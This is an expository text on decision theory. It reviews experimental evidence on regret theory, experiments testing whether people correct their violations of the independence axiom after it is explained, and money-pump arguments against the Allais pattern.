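Humphrey repeated the test with 80 people, mostly social science students at Nottingham, who played one of their choices for real money. Everyone saw three versions of each set, which differed in how the screen displayed the outcomes and shared some questions:

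| Prizes in A, B and C | Cycles in the regret direction | Cycles in the other direction |
|---|---|---|
| £18, £8, £4 | 31 of 240 | 3 of 240 |
| £31.50, £14, £7 | 31 of 240 | 0 of 240 |
| £32, £15, £12.50 | 28 of 240 | 4 of 240 |

Raising the prizes by 75% did not change the number of regret cycles. Humphrey included the last set, in which C had only a 70% chance of paying, because an attraction to sure outcomes might have caused the cycles in the other two. The cycles persisted in this set, so that attraction can't be the only cause.

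Choice noise could still account for part of the asymmetry, but simple errors explain the answers badly in one version with the £18, £8 and £4 prizes. In that version, 35 people ranked C above B and B above A. If someone with this ranking slips when choosing between A and C, the result looks like a regret cycle. If she slips between A and B instead, the result is another ordinary ranking, with C first and B last. She should slip least often between A and C, because they are furthest apart in her ranking. Yet thirteen people showed the cycle and only one showed the other ranking.

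Still, about seven in eight answers to these sets were transitive, although Humphrey and earlier experimenters had chosen the numbers to bring out cycles.

### Splitting an event in two

Most early tests of regret theory varied how the outcomes lined up to see whether choices changed. This usually changed the display as well. In the second choice between 3,000 and 4,000, for example, a researcher showing separate draws has to split the chance of winning 4,000 into two columns, 5% where both lotteries pay and 15% where only the 4,000 lottery does. If the tickets overlap, a single 20% column is enough. The 3,000 appears in two columns either way.

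In 1993 Starmer and Sugden found that splitting an event in this way can alone shift choices. More people choose an option when its prize appears in two columns instead of one, even though the prize's total probability is the same. They concluded that much of the earlier evidence for regret had come from such splits. In the second choice between 3,000 and 4,000, both explanations predict that people will lean towards the 4,000 when the draws are separate.

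One explanation applies the decision weights of prospect theory to each column separately. With the weighting formula from 1992, a 60% chance has a weight of 0.47, while two 30% chances have a combined weight of 0.64. This explanation is incompatible with the 1992 theory itself, which ranks outcomes and gives a prize the same total weight however many columns it fills. Under this principle, which Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998) call coalescing, combining two branches of a gamble that have the same outcome should make no difference. Event splitting violates coalescing, so the finding counts against both the ranked version of prospect theory and the early evidence for regret.

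It also cast doubt on the evidence from choice cycles. In the original displays, B's £8 filled two columns next to A but only one next to C, which would make B more attractive in the first comparison than in the second. Starmer and Sugden repeated the test with the number of columns fixed. With prizes of £18, £8 and £4, 11.1% of people made regret cycles and 3.3% made the opposite cycles, compared with 12.2% and 2.2% in the original display.

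Humphrey noticed that different people had seen the two displays and that the second group seemed more cautious, which could have hidden an effect of splitting. He therefore showed every version to the same 80 people. With the £32 set, 14 people made regret cycles when B's prize was split unevenly and 6 did when it was not. This was the only significant difference between versions, and splitting had no significant effect on the individual choices behind it. He concluded that regret combined with an effect of the display explained his data best.

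### When the display changes

Researchers who study regret have mostly presented choices in a matrix, with one row for each option and one column for each state. This makes it easy to see what the other option would have paid in the same state. Raymond Battalio and colleagues in 1990, and David Harless in 1992, found that the supposed effects of regret shrank greatly in other formats. Harless printed each option as a separate strip, divided only where its own payoff changed.

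Starmer and Sugden found the same in 1998. With strips, regret cycles still occurred for some sets of prizes, but less often, at around 9%. For other sets, the asymmetry disappeared. They concluded that regret matters only when the display draws attention to comparisons within a state.

This limits what regret can explain about the certainty effect. Kahneman and Tversky's booklets described each option's outcomes and chances in words, without a matrix, and the common ratio effect was strong. However, a sure sum may be an exception to the rule about displays. A person can see without a matrix that she could have had 3,000 if the gamble fails, but in the second choice she would have to work out how often one option pays and the other does not.

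Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment, in which money managers chose between bets on the Dow Jones index, is harder for regret theory to explain. Each manager made two choices, which differed only in an amount that both options paid in the same states. In regret theory these states contribute zero to the comparison, so a regret-averse manager should have made the same choice both times. But about half switched, and regret, at least in this form, cannot have caused that.

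Later research on transitivity has also counted against the theory. Loomes and Sugden had hoped that regret would explain why people often choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Loomes and Pogrebna (2016) tested a very general model of noisy preferences and found that intransitive choices are not the main cause. In 2015, Aurélien Baillon, Han Bleichrodt and Alessandra Cillo ran a test that was unusually favourable to regret theory. They first measured each participant's preferences, then used the results to design choices in which the theory predicted that person would prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, but they found few such cycles.

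The dispute covers intransitive choice in general. In 1969 Amos Tversky offered people a series of lotteries, from a 7/24 chance of $5 to an 11/24 chance of $4, each with a slightly better chance of a slightly smaller prize than the one before. Some people preferred each lottery to the next, but preferred the last to the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that others replicated his results, but that researchers still disagree about how much evidence there is of truly intransitive preferences.

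Some evidence still supports regret theory. People make a modest number of choice cycles, mostly in the direction the theory predicts, and event splitting does not account for all of them. But these effects are smaller and more fragile than the common ratio effect, which the theory was supposed to help explain.

### Evidence that people feel regret

The formula has no term for whether a person will learn what the other option would have paid. Real regret presumably depends on this, and psychologists have directly tested whether it does.

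In experiments published in 1996, Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues asked people to choose between a safer and a riskier gamble that they found about equally attractive. Everyone would learn the result of the gamble they chose. Some people would also learn the result of the riskier gamble whatever they chose, and others the result of the safer one. People tended to choose the gamble whose result they would learn anyway, which let them avoid finding out what the rejected one would have paid.

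Avoiding regret can make people bolder as well as more cautious. It might also explain why people give special weight to a sure sum. Someone who gambles and loses always knows that she could have had a sure 3,000, but someone who takes the 3,000 may never learn how the gamble would have turned out. If both options are uncertain and she learns only the result of the one she picks, she is shielded from regret whichever she chooses. This explanation doesn't require people to react disproportionately to large gaps between payoffs, only to dislike learning that the other option would have paid more.

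The Dutch Postcode Lottery provides a test outside the laboratory. Ticket numbers are home postcodes, so people who didn't buy a ticket will hear from neighbours who did if their postcode wins. Zeelenberg and Rik Pieters (2004) compared it with the Dutch State Lottery, where people who don't play cannot tell whether they would have won. The regret people expected to feel helped predict whether they intended to play the Postcode Lottery, but not the State Lottery. This fits the idea that feedback matters. However, the study relied on self-reported feelings and intentions, and people who already want to play may be more willing to say they would regret missing out.

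Somasundaram and Diecidue (2017), in *Regret theory and risk attitudes*, measured regret and risk attitudes together, with and without feedback about the rejected option. Most people were averse to regret, but their risk attitudes did not match what regret theory predicts for regret-averse people.

Nathalie Camille and colleagues (2004) looked for regret more directly by having people choose between two wheels of fortune and rate how they felt about the result. Healthy people who could see both results felt worse about a win if the other wheel would have paid more, and they learned to make choices that reduced regret. Patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes, responded to their own wins and losses but hardly at all to what the other wheel would have paid, and they did not learn to avoid regret. The study had few patients, and such damage can also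 impair other kinds of learning.

Giorgio Coricelli and colleagues (2005) scanned healthy volunteers during a similar task. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex increased with the gap between what people won and what they could have won. As the task went on, they increasingly chose to avoid regret, and activity in the same region and in the amygdala rose before they chose.

These experiments are strong evidence that regret influences choice, but weaker evidence that it produces the certainty effect. The volunteers in the brain studies repeatedly saw the outcome of the option they had rejected and could learn from it, whereas most people in the classic experiments answered hypothetical questions once and never saw a result.

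### Is it rational to avoid regret?

Loomes and Sugden intended regret theory as an account of rational choice as well as a description. They saw nothing irrational in feeling regret, and thought that a person who knows she will feel it can reasonably take it into account. On this view, winning nothing is worse after turning down a sure 3,000 than when there was nothing to turn down. Savage had warned that redescribing outcomes in this way can make a theory true by definition, but regret theory avoids this problem because people's choices in the Dow Jones bets could contradict it.

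The defence of choosing to avoid regret is strongest when the person would actually feel regret. A woman who will never learn what she missed, or would not mind if she did, gains nothing by choosing a lottery that is less likely to pay. Even for someone who would feel regret, the best advice may be to try to feel less of it. If she took the better lottery and lost, she made the right choice with the information she had, and blaming herself seems mistaken.

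Bleichrodt and Peter Wakker reviewed the objections to the theory in 2015. The best known is that it gives up transitivity, which many people find harder to abandon than independence. In the example with £18, £8 and £4, whichever option the person considers, she prefers one of the others. Comparing them in pairs does not settle which one she should take when offered all three, so the theory needs a further rule for choices among more than two options. Critics add that someone could exploit her by selling her one swap after another. Defenders reply that she would notice and stop.

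Loomes and Sugden answer the charge of inconsistency by arguing that A is a different prospect when the alternative is B than when it is C, because the possible regrets differ. Koch and colleagues have turned this idea into a set of axioms. They apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to a larger set of outcomes, each of which specifies what the person chose, what she got and what every other option would have given her. Even if she cares about regret, her preferences over lotteries of these outcomes can be complete, transitive and continuous and satisfy independence.

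In the ordinary description, the second choice between 3,000 and 4,000 is the first one mixed with a 75% chance of nothing, so independence requires the same answer in both. In the fuller description, it isn't such a mixture if the draws are separate, because she can then win 4,000 when the other option would have paid nothing, which cannot happen in the first choice. Switching to the 4,000 therefore does not violate independence.

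Koch and colleagues treat choice cycles in the same way. Suppose that three medical treatments each give one of three equally likely health scores, and that their results are independent:

| Treatment | Possible scores |
|---|---|
| a | 2, 4, 9 |
| b | 1, 6, 8 |
| c | 3, 5, 7 |

If a patient only wants to do better than she would have done with the alternative, she prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, because the first treatment in each pair has a 5/9 chance of giving the better result. These preferences aren't circular in the fuller description, where having a instead of b is different from having a instead of c, but that doesn't help a patient who has to pick one of the three. Koch and colleagues show that she can get a transitive ranking by comparing each treatment with a fixed list of all three. Her preference between two treatments may then depend on a third that is on the list but that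 she can't have.

The axioms also allow strange preferences. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil imagined someone who must choose between two games of Russian roulette, one with a 1/6 chance of dying and the other with a 1/7 chance. She gives an option credit only if it saves her when the other would have killed her, and she gives the more dangerous option twice as much credit for this. If the results are independent, there is a 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 chance that the more dangerous option saves her when the safer one would have killed her. The chance of the reverse is 6/7 × 1/6 = 6/42, which counts as only 3/42 because she gives it half the credit. She therefore chooses the 1/6 chance of dying.

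Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers make sense for a judge choosing between releasing someone before trial and requiring cash bail. Bail might prevent a few more new arrests on average, but it might also lead to the arrest of people who would not have been arrested if released, and a judge may give more weight to the harm she causes than to the harm she prevents. This shows that the structure is not always absurd, but a judge who counted the burden of bail against it could reach the same decision without considering what would have happened to each person otherwise.

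Adding one more axiom turns their theory back into the standard one. This axiom requires a person to be indifferent between two situations if she takes the same action in both and has the same chances of each result, whatever the rejected options would have given her. Loomes and Sugden's regretful chooser rejects it. The other axioms are compatible with accepting or rejecting it, so we cannot show from coherence alone that she is wrong to care about what she missed, or that she has a good reason to.

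## Do people keep the pattern once the axiom is explained?

Coherence alone does not show that people who break independence are wrong, but we can also ask whether they would change their answers after seeing the conflict. Savage changed one of his and called his original answer an error. Allais thought a prudent person could see the same conflict and keep both answers. If most people would do as Savage did, their violations are mistakes by their own standards, and expected utility theory can remain the norm they are trying to follow even though it describes their choices badly. If most would do as Allais expected, the violations may be preferences, and the theory is in doubt as a norm too.

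In 2010, Gilboa turned this into a criterion by which a choice is irrational for a particular person if she wants to change it after seeing what she chose and hearing an explanation of the principle she broke. He wrote that when their axioms fail, decision theorists can either change the theory to fit people or "preach" it to them. If people keep their answers after hearing the explanation, the axiom is not a requirement of rationality for them. One weakness of the criterion is that it also counts a person as rational if she keeps her answer because she did not understand the explanation.

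Starmer had explained in 2005 why ordinary choice experiments cannot settle the matter. He objected that Friedman and Savage, in their 1952 argument, offered no evidence that people act on the principles they find appealing. Since people may not act on those principles, we cannot tell from their choices alone what they think of the axiom, however many take Gambles 1 and 4. An experimenter has to present both the principle and the choices to the same person.

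### Slovic and Tversky's 29 subjects

In the 1960s the decision researcher Kenneth MacCrimmon talked to participants about the axioms they had violated and let them change their choices. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's questions about hypothetical money. Before everyone chose again, those who had violated the sure-thing principle read an argument for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read an argument for Allais's pattern.

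Few people changed their answers after the arguments, and violating the principle was still the most common pattern. Many economists concluded that violations express real preferences. But 29 people are too few for much statistical analysis, and nobody had any money at stake.

### Picking a rule before choosing

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people what they thought of the axioms before showing them any lotteries. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, saw six axioms presented as rules that could determine their choices. Coloured circles stood for unspecified lotteries with prizes of up to $30. If a participant chose one lottery over another, the independence rule would apply the matching choice after both had been mixed with the same third lottery. If she turned the rule down, she would make that choice herself. Any of these decisions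 could determine her pay, so accepting the rule meant giving up control over a choice she had not seen.

Even so, 83% picked independence. Participants then chose between lotteries, including three pairs of questions on which people in earlier studies had often violated independence. Of those who had picked the rule, 75% broke it at least once. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them each violation beside the rule, and they could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

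To check whether people would accept any rule at all, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom. The opposite of independence reverses a person's preference whenever both lotteries are mixed with a third. Only 14% picked it. In a shorter online version with 500 people, 75% picked independence and 25% its opposite. The table gives the outcome of each violation by someone who had picked the rule in question:

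| Rule | Violations | Left everything as it was | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Its opposite, laboratory | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Its opposite, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

These are percentages of violations, not of people. The 96 violations in the top row came from roughly 70 participants, some of whom are counted two or three times.

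In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, people who had violated independence changed their choices to fit the axiom about twice as often as they dropped it. Across all six axioms, people changed their choices in 47% of violations and dropped the axiom in 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations of the standard axioms can be mistakes and often are, though they warn against generalising. Independence is one of the weaker cases for this conclusion.

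Anyone who violates the opposite rule has obeyed independence on that pair of questions. Online, such people changed consistent answers into inconsistent ones in 31% of cases to satisfy a rule that makes little sense. Others changed their answers to satisfy independence just as often. Some of the apparent corrections may therefore show only that people will follow whichever rule is on the screen. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute the similarity partly to inattentive online participants. In the laboratory, the rates were 34% for independence and 24% for the opposite rule, but the second figure comes from only 29 violations.

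The online participants also took a test of cognitive reflection, which consists of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. People with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. For people with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%. The more reflective group thus corrected their choices less often, whereas we would expect them to do so more often if violations of independence were mistakes that careful thought removes. Nielsen and Rehbeck caution that this is only a correlation, with several possible explanations.

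### The violations that nobody resolved

In nearly half of the laboratory violations of independence, participants kept both the rule and the choices that broke it, perhaps deliberately. Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler have argued that a person can reasonably accept a general rule and still go against it in a particular case, much as someone may believe in keeping promises and break one. On this reading, these participants agreed with Allais about the lotteries they were offered.

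But the results for stochastic dominance suggest that failing to correct a violation is poor evidence of rejecting the axiom. Dominance was the most popular of the six rules, picked by 90% of participants, yet they left 49% of their dominance violations unchanged. Few of them can have objected in principle to getting better chances of more money.

People who left violations unresolved may not have seen the conflict. For the three axioms that Nielsen and Rehbeck explained with mixtures of lotteries, between 41% and 49% of violations were unresolved, compared with between 13% and 19% for the other three, including transitivity. Tiredness may also have contributed. Across the axioms, people left 31% of violations alone at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. In another treatment, where choosing for oneself cost $1 and people faced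 more revisions, that share rose from 33% to 65%.

In the laboratory study, people corrected about a third of their violations of independence and rejected the axiom in about a sixth. The rest cannot fairly be counted as evidence that people accept the axiom or that they reject it.

### An argument for each side

In a study published in 2024, Humphrey and N.-Y. Kruse reused Slovic and Tversky's 1974 design. They recruited 147 people through the University of Osnabrück and paid each of them for one randomly selected choice. The two main questions showed lotteries as strips of numbered tickets. Tickets 26 to 100 paid the same in both options, so under the sure-thing principle people should ignore them. As in the 1974 study, each person then read an argument against her choices and chose again.

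| First answers | Argument they read | Obeyed the principle afterwards | Violated it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 obeyed the principle | Allais's | 54 | 33 |
| 60 violated it | Savage's | 32 | 28 |

The number of violators hardly changed, from 60 to 61, or about 41% both times, but their choices shifted towards Allais's pattern. At first they were divided fairly evenly between that pattern and its reverse. Afterwards 50 people chose Allais's pattern and only 11 the reverse. Most of those who started with the reverse pattern gave it up when they read Savage's argument, and 31 people who had obeyed the principle adopted Allais's pattern when they read Allais's argument.

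Humphrey and Kruse conclude that violating the sure-thing principle can be reasonable, and that Allais's argument was more persuasive than Savage's. The second conclusion is doubtful. It rests on 31 people switching from obeying the principle to Allais's pattern and only 16 switching the other way, but far more people could have made the first switch. Allais's argument persuaded 31 of its 87 readers, or 36%. The published counts imply that between 33 and 42 people began with Allais's pattern, so Savage's argument persuaded between 38% and 48% of them, at least as large a share.

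Humphrey and Kruse acknowledge that their design also helped produce the change in direction. They gave participants no defence of the reverse pattern to read because they knew of none. The lack of a defence is itself informative, since people readily abandoned a violation they had no reason for.

The results count against the idea that everyone who understands the principle will accept it. However, 65 of the 147 people switched from obeying it to violating it, or the reverse, after reading a single argument. Only 17 chose Allais's pattern both times, compared with 54 who obeyed the principle both times. If one argument can change so many people's choices, many of their answers were probably never settled preferences.

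### Violations that people stand by

Herweg and colleagues kept Nielsen and Rehbeck's three stages but changed several features that might have favoured the axioms. They left out the opposite rules and called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of decision rules. They also let all participants revise any choice, including those that already fitted an axiom, and showed all the choices relevant to an axiom together. Their main analysis covers 237 people tested in Bonn in 2022.

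They did not test independence in full. The closest of their four axioms is branch independence, which applies when two lotteries share a chance of the same payoff. Replacing that payoff with another in both lotteries should not change the choice. Common consequence problems, such as Allais's, test this axiom. Another axiom, which they call consistency, requires people to treat two lotteries as interchangeable if both offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities.

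Herweg and colleagues classify a violation as a mistake if the person ends up accepting the axiom and has changed her choices to fit it. They classify it as intentional if she ends up without the axiom and still violates it. About 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional. The last two columns give this share for each axiom, first for everyone and then only for those who had picked the axiom at the start:

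| Axiom | Picked at the start | Intentional, everyone | Intentional, people who had picked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 83% | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 68% | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 54% | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 40% | 91% | 63% |

For branch independence, the percentages correspond to 58 people whose violations were intentional and 6 whose violations were mistakes. This is the most striking support for Allais in any of these experiments.

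But "intentional" may be too strong a word. The study counted a violation as a mistake only if the participant went back and changed something. Someone who declined the axiom at the start, violated it and then clicked through the revision screens without changing anything was counted as violating it intentionally. About 71% of the intentional cases involved people who had never picked the axiom. They may not have rejected it, since a person can agree with a rule and still prefer to make her own choices. The other 29% are more convincing evidence of intentional violation, because these people had picked the axiom and dropped it after seeing what it required.

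### Breaking independence into smaller steps

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one axiom at a time. They found that people who had picked transitivity were more likely to correct violations of it than people who had picked its opposite. The same was true of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that someone who chooses A from A, B and C should also choose A when only A and B are available. For the independence axiom, which is separate despite the similar name, they found no reliable difference either in the laboratory or online.

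They then ran a new experiment with 451 Americans on the axiom about irrelevant alternatives and confirmed the original result on a smaller scale. People who had picked the axiom but violated it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. This supports the view that some violations of that axiom are mistakes, but it does not bear on the certainty effect, because the axiom does not involve mixing lotteries. The distinction matters for how economists use the 2022 study. Bayle and colleagues reviewed 86 later papers that cite it, and 55 of them used it as evidence or motivation for treating violations of the axioms as mistakes.

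Bayle and colleagues suggest that people reject independence as a norm, but also that the axiom may be too complex for them to notice when they have broken it. These explanations have opposite implications for Gilboa's criterion, and a researcher who finds no corrections cannot tell which one applies.

One way to reduce the complexity is to divide the axiom into steps that people can follow. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, did this with 596 Cornell students who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. They split independence into six simpler axioms, each of which required the same choice in two versions of a question. One required people to choose the same way whether they already knew a decision would arise or had to commit in advance. Another required the same choice between two-stage gambles as between single-stage gambles with the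 chances already multiplied out.

When a student's answers differed, the software showed both on one screen and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. Among the 237 students who returned for a second session a few weeks later, the share of possible inconsistencies that actually occurred fell from 22.4% at the start to 8.4% at the end. For the axiom about multiplying out the chances, it fell from 26.1%, the highest of the six, to 8.9%.

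Kahneman and Tversky had already used a two-stage game to trace part of the certainty effect to that step. The Cornell results suggest that many people who see the two-stage and single-stage versions together decide that their answers should match. The axiom about committing in advance is relevant to Allais's reply to Samuelson that a gamble looks different before any of its uncertainty has been resolved. By the end, at most 11% of the students' answers differed on that axiom.

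The exception was an axiom that requires a later investment choice not to depend on whether the person got there by turning down a safe investment. The rate of inconsistency with it was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. Benjamin and colleagues found that about as many students became more cautious after giving up the safe investment as became bolder, so a theory like regret theory may not explain these inconsistencies.

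The students may have been trying to please the experimenters. They revised 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs they saw but only 1.9% of the pairs that already matched, so they were not changing answers whenever someone asked. However, only students shown an inconsistent pair could take the screen as a hint that something was wrong, and the same student could face the question several times. Students' answers in the two sessions agreed somewhat more after revision (72.2%) than before it (68.1%), which suggests that the revisions brought them slightly closer to stable preferences.

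Students who revised their answers said in 45.7% of cases that they had made a mistake, and in 38.4% that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. The second reason fits Bell and colleagues' doubt that people's utilities exist before someone helps construct them.

### Why the experiments disagree

The largest known difference between the studies is which participants they count. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had picked an axiom and then violated it. Someone who turned down independence, violated it and would have defended her choices was never offered a revision. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their data to people who had picked each axiom, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points. For dominance, mistakes then clearly outnumbered intentional violations.

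The way researchers state an axiom probably matters as well. Nielsen and Rehbeck used coloured circles, which don't show that the rule might require someone to give up a sure sum, or to pass over a larger prize in a second question because she took the sure one in the first. A person can like the rule in that form without having considered the cases that troubled Allais. Slovic and Tversky, like Humphrey and Kruse, explained the principle using the participant's own two choices. This made its consequences clearer, but it also let the researchers give her a reason to violate it. No experiment has yet compared the two approaches directly.

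The standard axioms may have looked better because they were shown next to implausible alternatives. When Nielsen and Rehbeck presented axioms alongside their opposites, 82% of participants picked branch independence. Only 40% did in Herweg and colleagues' study, which left out the opposites. But the participants, pictures and explanations also differed between the studies, so the opposites may account for only part of the gap.

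The display seems to matter less than one might expect. Herweg and colleagues thought people might defend more violations if they could see the possibility of regret. Some participants saw the lotteries in a matrix, others saw them described in words, and another 112 saw them in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plain format, which hides how the options' payoffs are connected. The share of intentional violations of branch independence was 91% in the first two formats combined and 86.5% in the plain format. Dominance violations disappeared in the plain format, where it was easy to see which lottery was better.

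Pressure to please the experimenter is harder to measure. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to reduce it by confronting people with a rule they had picked themselves, instead of advice from an expert. Humphrey and Kruse gave people expert arguments, and 53% of those who read Savage's switched to obeying the principle, while 36% of those who read Allais's switched to his pattern. If people had simply been obeying the expert, these shares should have been the same. In a separate experiment, Kruse found that showing people both arguments instead of one made no difference to how many switched. These results rule out blind obedience, but people may still have taken an economist's argument as a hint.

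### Where they agree

In every experiment that tested this, people violated an axiom about as often whether or not they had endorsed it. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, participants violated independence on 42% of the relevant questions if they had picked it as a rule and 39% if they had not. The rates in Herweg and colleagues' study, averaged over four axioms, were 41% and 39%, and Bayle and colleagues found 18% and 19% for the axiom about irrelevant alternatives. Starmer was therefore right to question Friedman and Savage's argument that an axiom's appeal is evidence that people obey it. Someone who violates an axiom may still think it is a good rule.

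In all the experiments, explanation also changed some people's minds and left others violating the axiom. The estimated share of each group depends so much on the design that no estimate can be taken as the true share of mistakes. The results differ on which violations people are most willing to correct. Dominance violations were corrected least often in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory study but were the most likely to count as mistakes in Herweg and colleagues' study.

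By Gilboa's criterion, independence is a requirement of rationality for some people and not for others. This fits his view that rationality is relative to the person, but it won't satisfy anyone who wants one standard for everybody. The psychologist Jonathan Baron has argued that the standard should come from philosophical argument alone, because a standard derived from what people do could not be used to identify their errors.

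## Is the pattern irrational? The exploitation argument and Buchak's defence

Baron wanted the standard to come from philosophical argument. The best-known argument against the certainty effect is that people who show it can end up paying for something they already had. Philosophers call such a person a money pump. The simple example we saw earlier was a person with circular preferences who pays for each swap around the circle. Violations of independence take longer to exploit because the trader has to make one offer before some of the uncertainty is resolved and another afterwards.

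### Paying to get back to the start

Suppose a woman shares the majority preferences from 1979. She prefers a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but she prefers a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. She holds a ticket for a two-stage game, with a 25% chance of reaching the second stage, which pays 3,000 for certain.

Before the draw, a trader offers to replace the sure payment with an 80% chance of 4,000, for a fee of 1. This would turn her 25% chance of 3,000 into a 20% chance of 4,000 (0.25 × 0.80). She prefers the 20% chance of 4,000, so she pays. If she reaches the second stage, she holds an 80% chance of 4,000, and the trader offers her the sure 3,000 back for another 1. She prefers the sure 3,000, so she pays again.

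| | If she had refused both trades | After the trades |
|---|---|---|
| She goes out at the first stage (75%) | 0 | −1 |
| She reaches the second stage (25%) | 3,000 | 2,998 |

She is worse off in both cases. The fees can be tiny, because the argument requires only that someone who prefers one option to another would pay something to get it.

Many people know the argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 blog post *The Allais Paradox*. In his game, a first draw gives players a 34% chance of reaching a second stage, which offers either $24,000 for certain or a 33/34 chance of $27,000. A switch determines which of the two they will play for. They pay a penny to flip it before the first draw and, if they reach the second stage, another penny to flip it back.

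In a comment on his follow-up post, *Zut Allais!*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued more generally that a step from 33% to 34% must count as much as a step from 99% to 100%, because new information can move a person from one part of the probability scale to another. If she values the steps differently, learning that she has survived the first draw changes which prize she wants, even though she knew all along that she might survive it and could have planned for that.

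### What the argument assumes

The argument makes three assumptions about the woman. Before the draw, she multiplies the probabilities of the two stages and judges her ticket by its overall chances. After the draw, she considers only what can still happen and ignores that she might have gone out. Finally, she pays for the first swap without considering that she will want to reverse it. Decision theorists call this naive choice, because she picks the plan she likes best without asking whether she will carry it out.

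Most people in Kahneman and Tversky's two-stage game took the 3,000 instead of multiplying out the stages, so they would have refused the first swap. A different trader could still profit from them by selling them a 20% chance of 4,000 in a single draw, describing the same chances as a two-stage game, and then charging them to change the prize to 3,000. To protect themselves, they would have to multiply out the stages and notice that the two descriptions are equivalent.

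In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond proved that a person must satisfy independence if she always carries out her plans and, at each step, considers only what can still happen. *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, starts from this theorem and argues for dropping the axiom. It points out that a person can stop the trader just by carrying out her plans, so she can safely violate independence if she is willing to take the past into account.

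### Seeing the second trade coming

A woman with foresight works backwards from the end. She knows she would swap back at the second stage, so she refuses the first swap because it would gain her nothing. Decision theorists call this sophisticated choice. One of Yudkowsky's readers gave the same answer, asking why he would pay a penny for a setting he knew he would later pay to undo.

She keeps her money but doesn't get what she wants. Before the draw she prefers a 20% chance of 4,000, which she could get by accepting the first swap and refusing the second. She can't rely on herself to refuse the second, so she would pay extra for a contract that stopped her from swapping back.

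In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a way to exploit this weakness. Suppose that she starts with a ticket for an 80% chance of 4,000 at the second stage, and that the trader promises to offer her a sure 3,000 instead if she reaches that stage. She knows that she would accept, so the promise turns her 20% chance of 4,000 into a 25% chance of 3,000, which she likes less. The trader offers to withdraw the promise for a fee of 1, and she pays. She has paid to keep a ticket that she could have kept for nothing by refusing both the fee and the later offer.

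*On The Independence Axiom* originally described sophisticated choosers as immune to money pumps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in a comment that they are not, and the essay now includes a correction.

Paying to limit one's own options can be sensible, as when people pay for savings accounts that they can't easily raid. Gustafsson agrees that paying the fee is rational for her, given what she prefers. He objects to the preferences that put her in this position.

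He also has a version for Allais's own choices, which we can work through with a coin toss. A woman who prefers Gambles 1 and 4 will receive Gamble 3 if the coin lands heads and Gamble 2 if it lands tails. She would pay $2 to swap Gamble 3 for Gamble 4, or to swap Gamble 2 for Gamble 1. But her overall chances before the toss are the same with or without the swaps:

| | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
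|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 3 on heads, Gamble 2 on tails | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| Gamble 4 on heads, Gamble 1 on tails | 5% | 50% | 45% |

If she foresees that the swaps will cost her $2 and leave her chances unchanged, she pays $1 beforehand to prevent them. This version does not assume independence, only that she dislikes a lottery that has the same chances as another but pays less whatever happens. Allais would have agreed with that assumption.

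Foresight can also make a person pay to avoid information, as the economist Peter Wakker pointed out in 1988. Suppose the woman in the two-stage game can choose her prize either before the draw or after learning that she has survived it. If she chooses beforehand, she gets a 20% chance of 4,000. If she waits, she will take the 3,000, which amounts to a 25% chance of 3,000 before the draw. She prefers the 20% chance of 4,000, so she would pay to choose before learning the result.

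An expected utility maximiser never avoids information that is free and affects nothing except the decision, because at worst she can ignore it. When people refuse medical tests, they often do so because they dread the result. The woman has nothing to dread, and avoids the information only because she expects to act on it in a way she now opposes.

### Keeping to the plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that she should pick the best plan at the start and carry it out, which he called resolute choice. She pays 1 for the first swap and turns down the sure 3,000 if she reaches the second stage, so she pays only once, for something she wanted. Information does not harm her either, because it does not change what she does.

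The difficulty comes at the second stage, where she keeps an 80% chance of 4,000 although she could have a sure 3,000. If she still prefers the 3,000, she is acting against her own preference. She adopted the plan because she preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000, but she can no longer choose either of those. If adopting the plan made her prefer the gamble, she avoids exploitation by abandoning the preferences that the argument was meant to criticise. Gustafsson counts such an escape as a victory for money-pump arguments.

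She might also care about keeping to her plans for its own sake. Gustafsson replies that having once decided to do something is not a reason to do it when the original reasons have gone. We admire people who keep promises that have become a burden, but usually because somebody else is relying on them, and nobody is relying on her to gamble.

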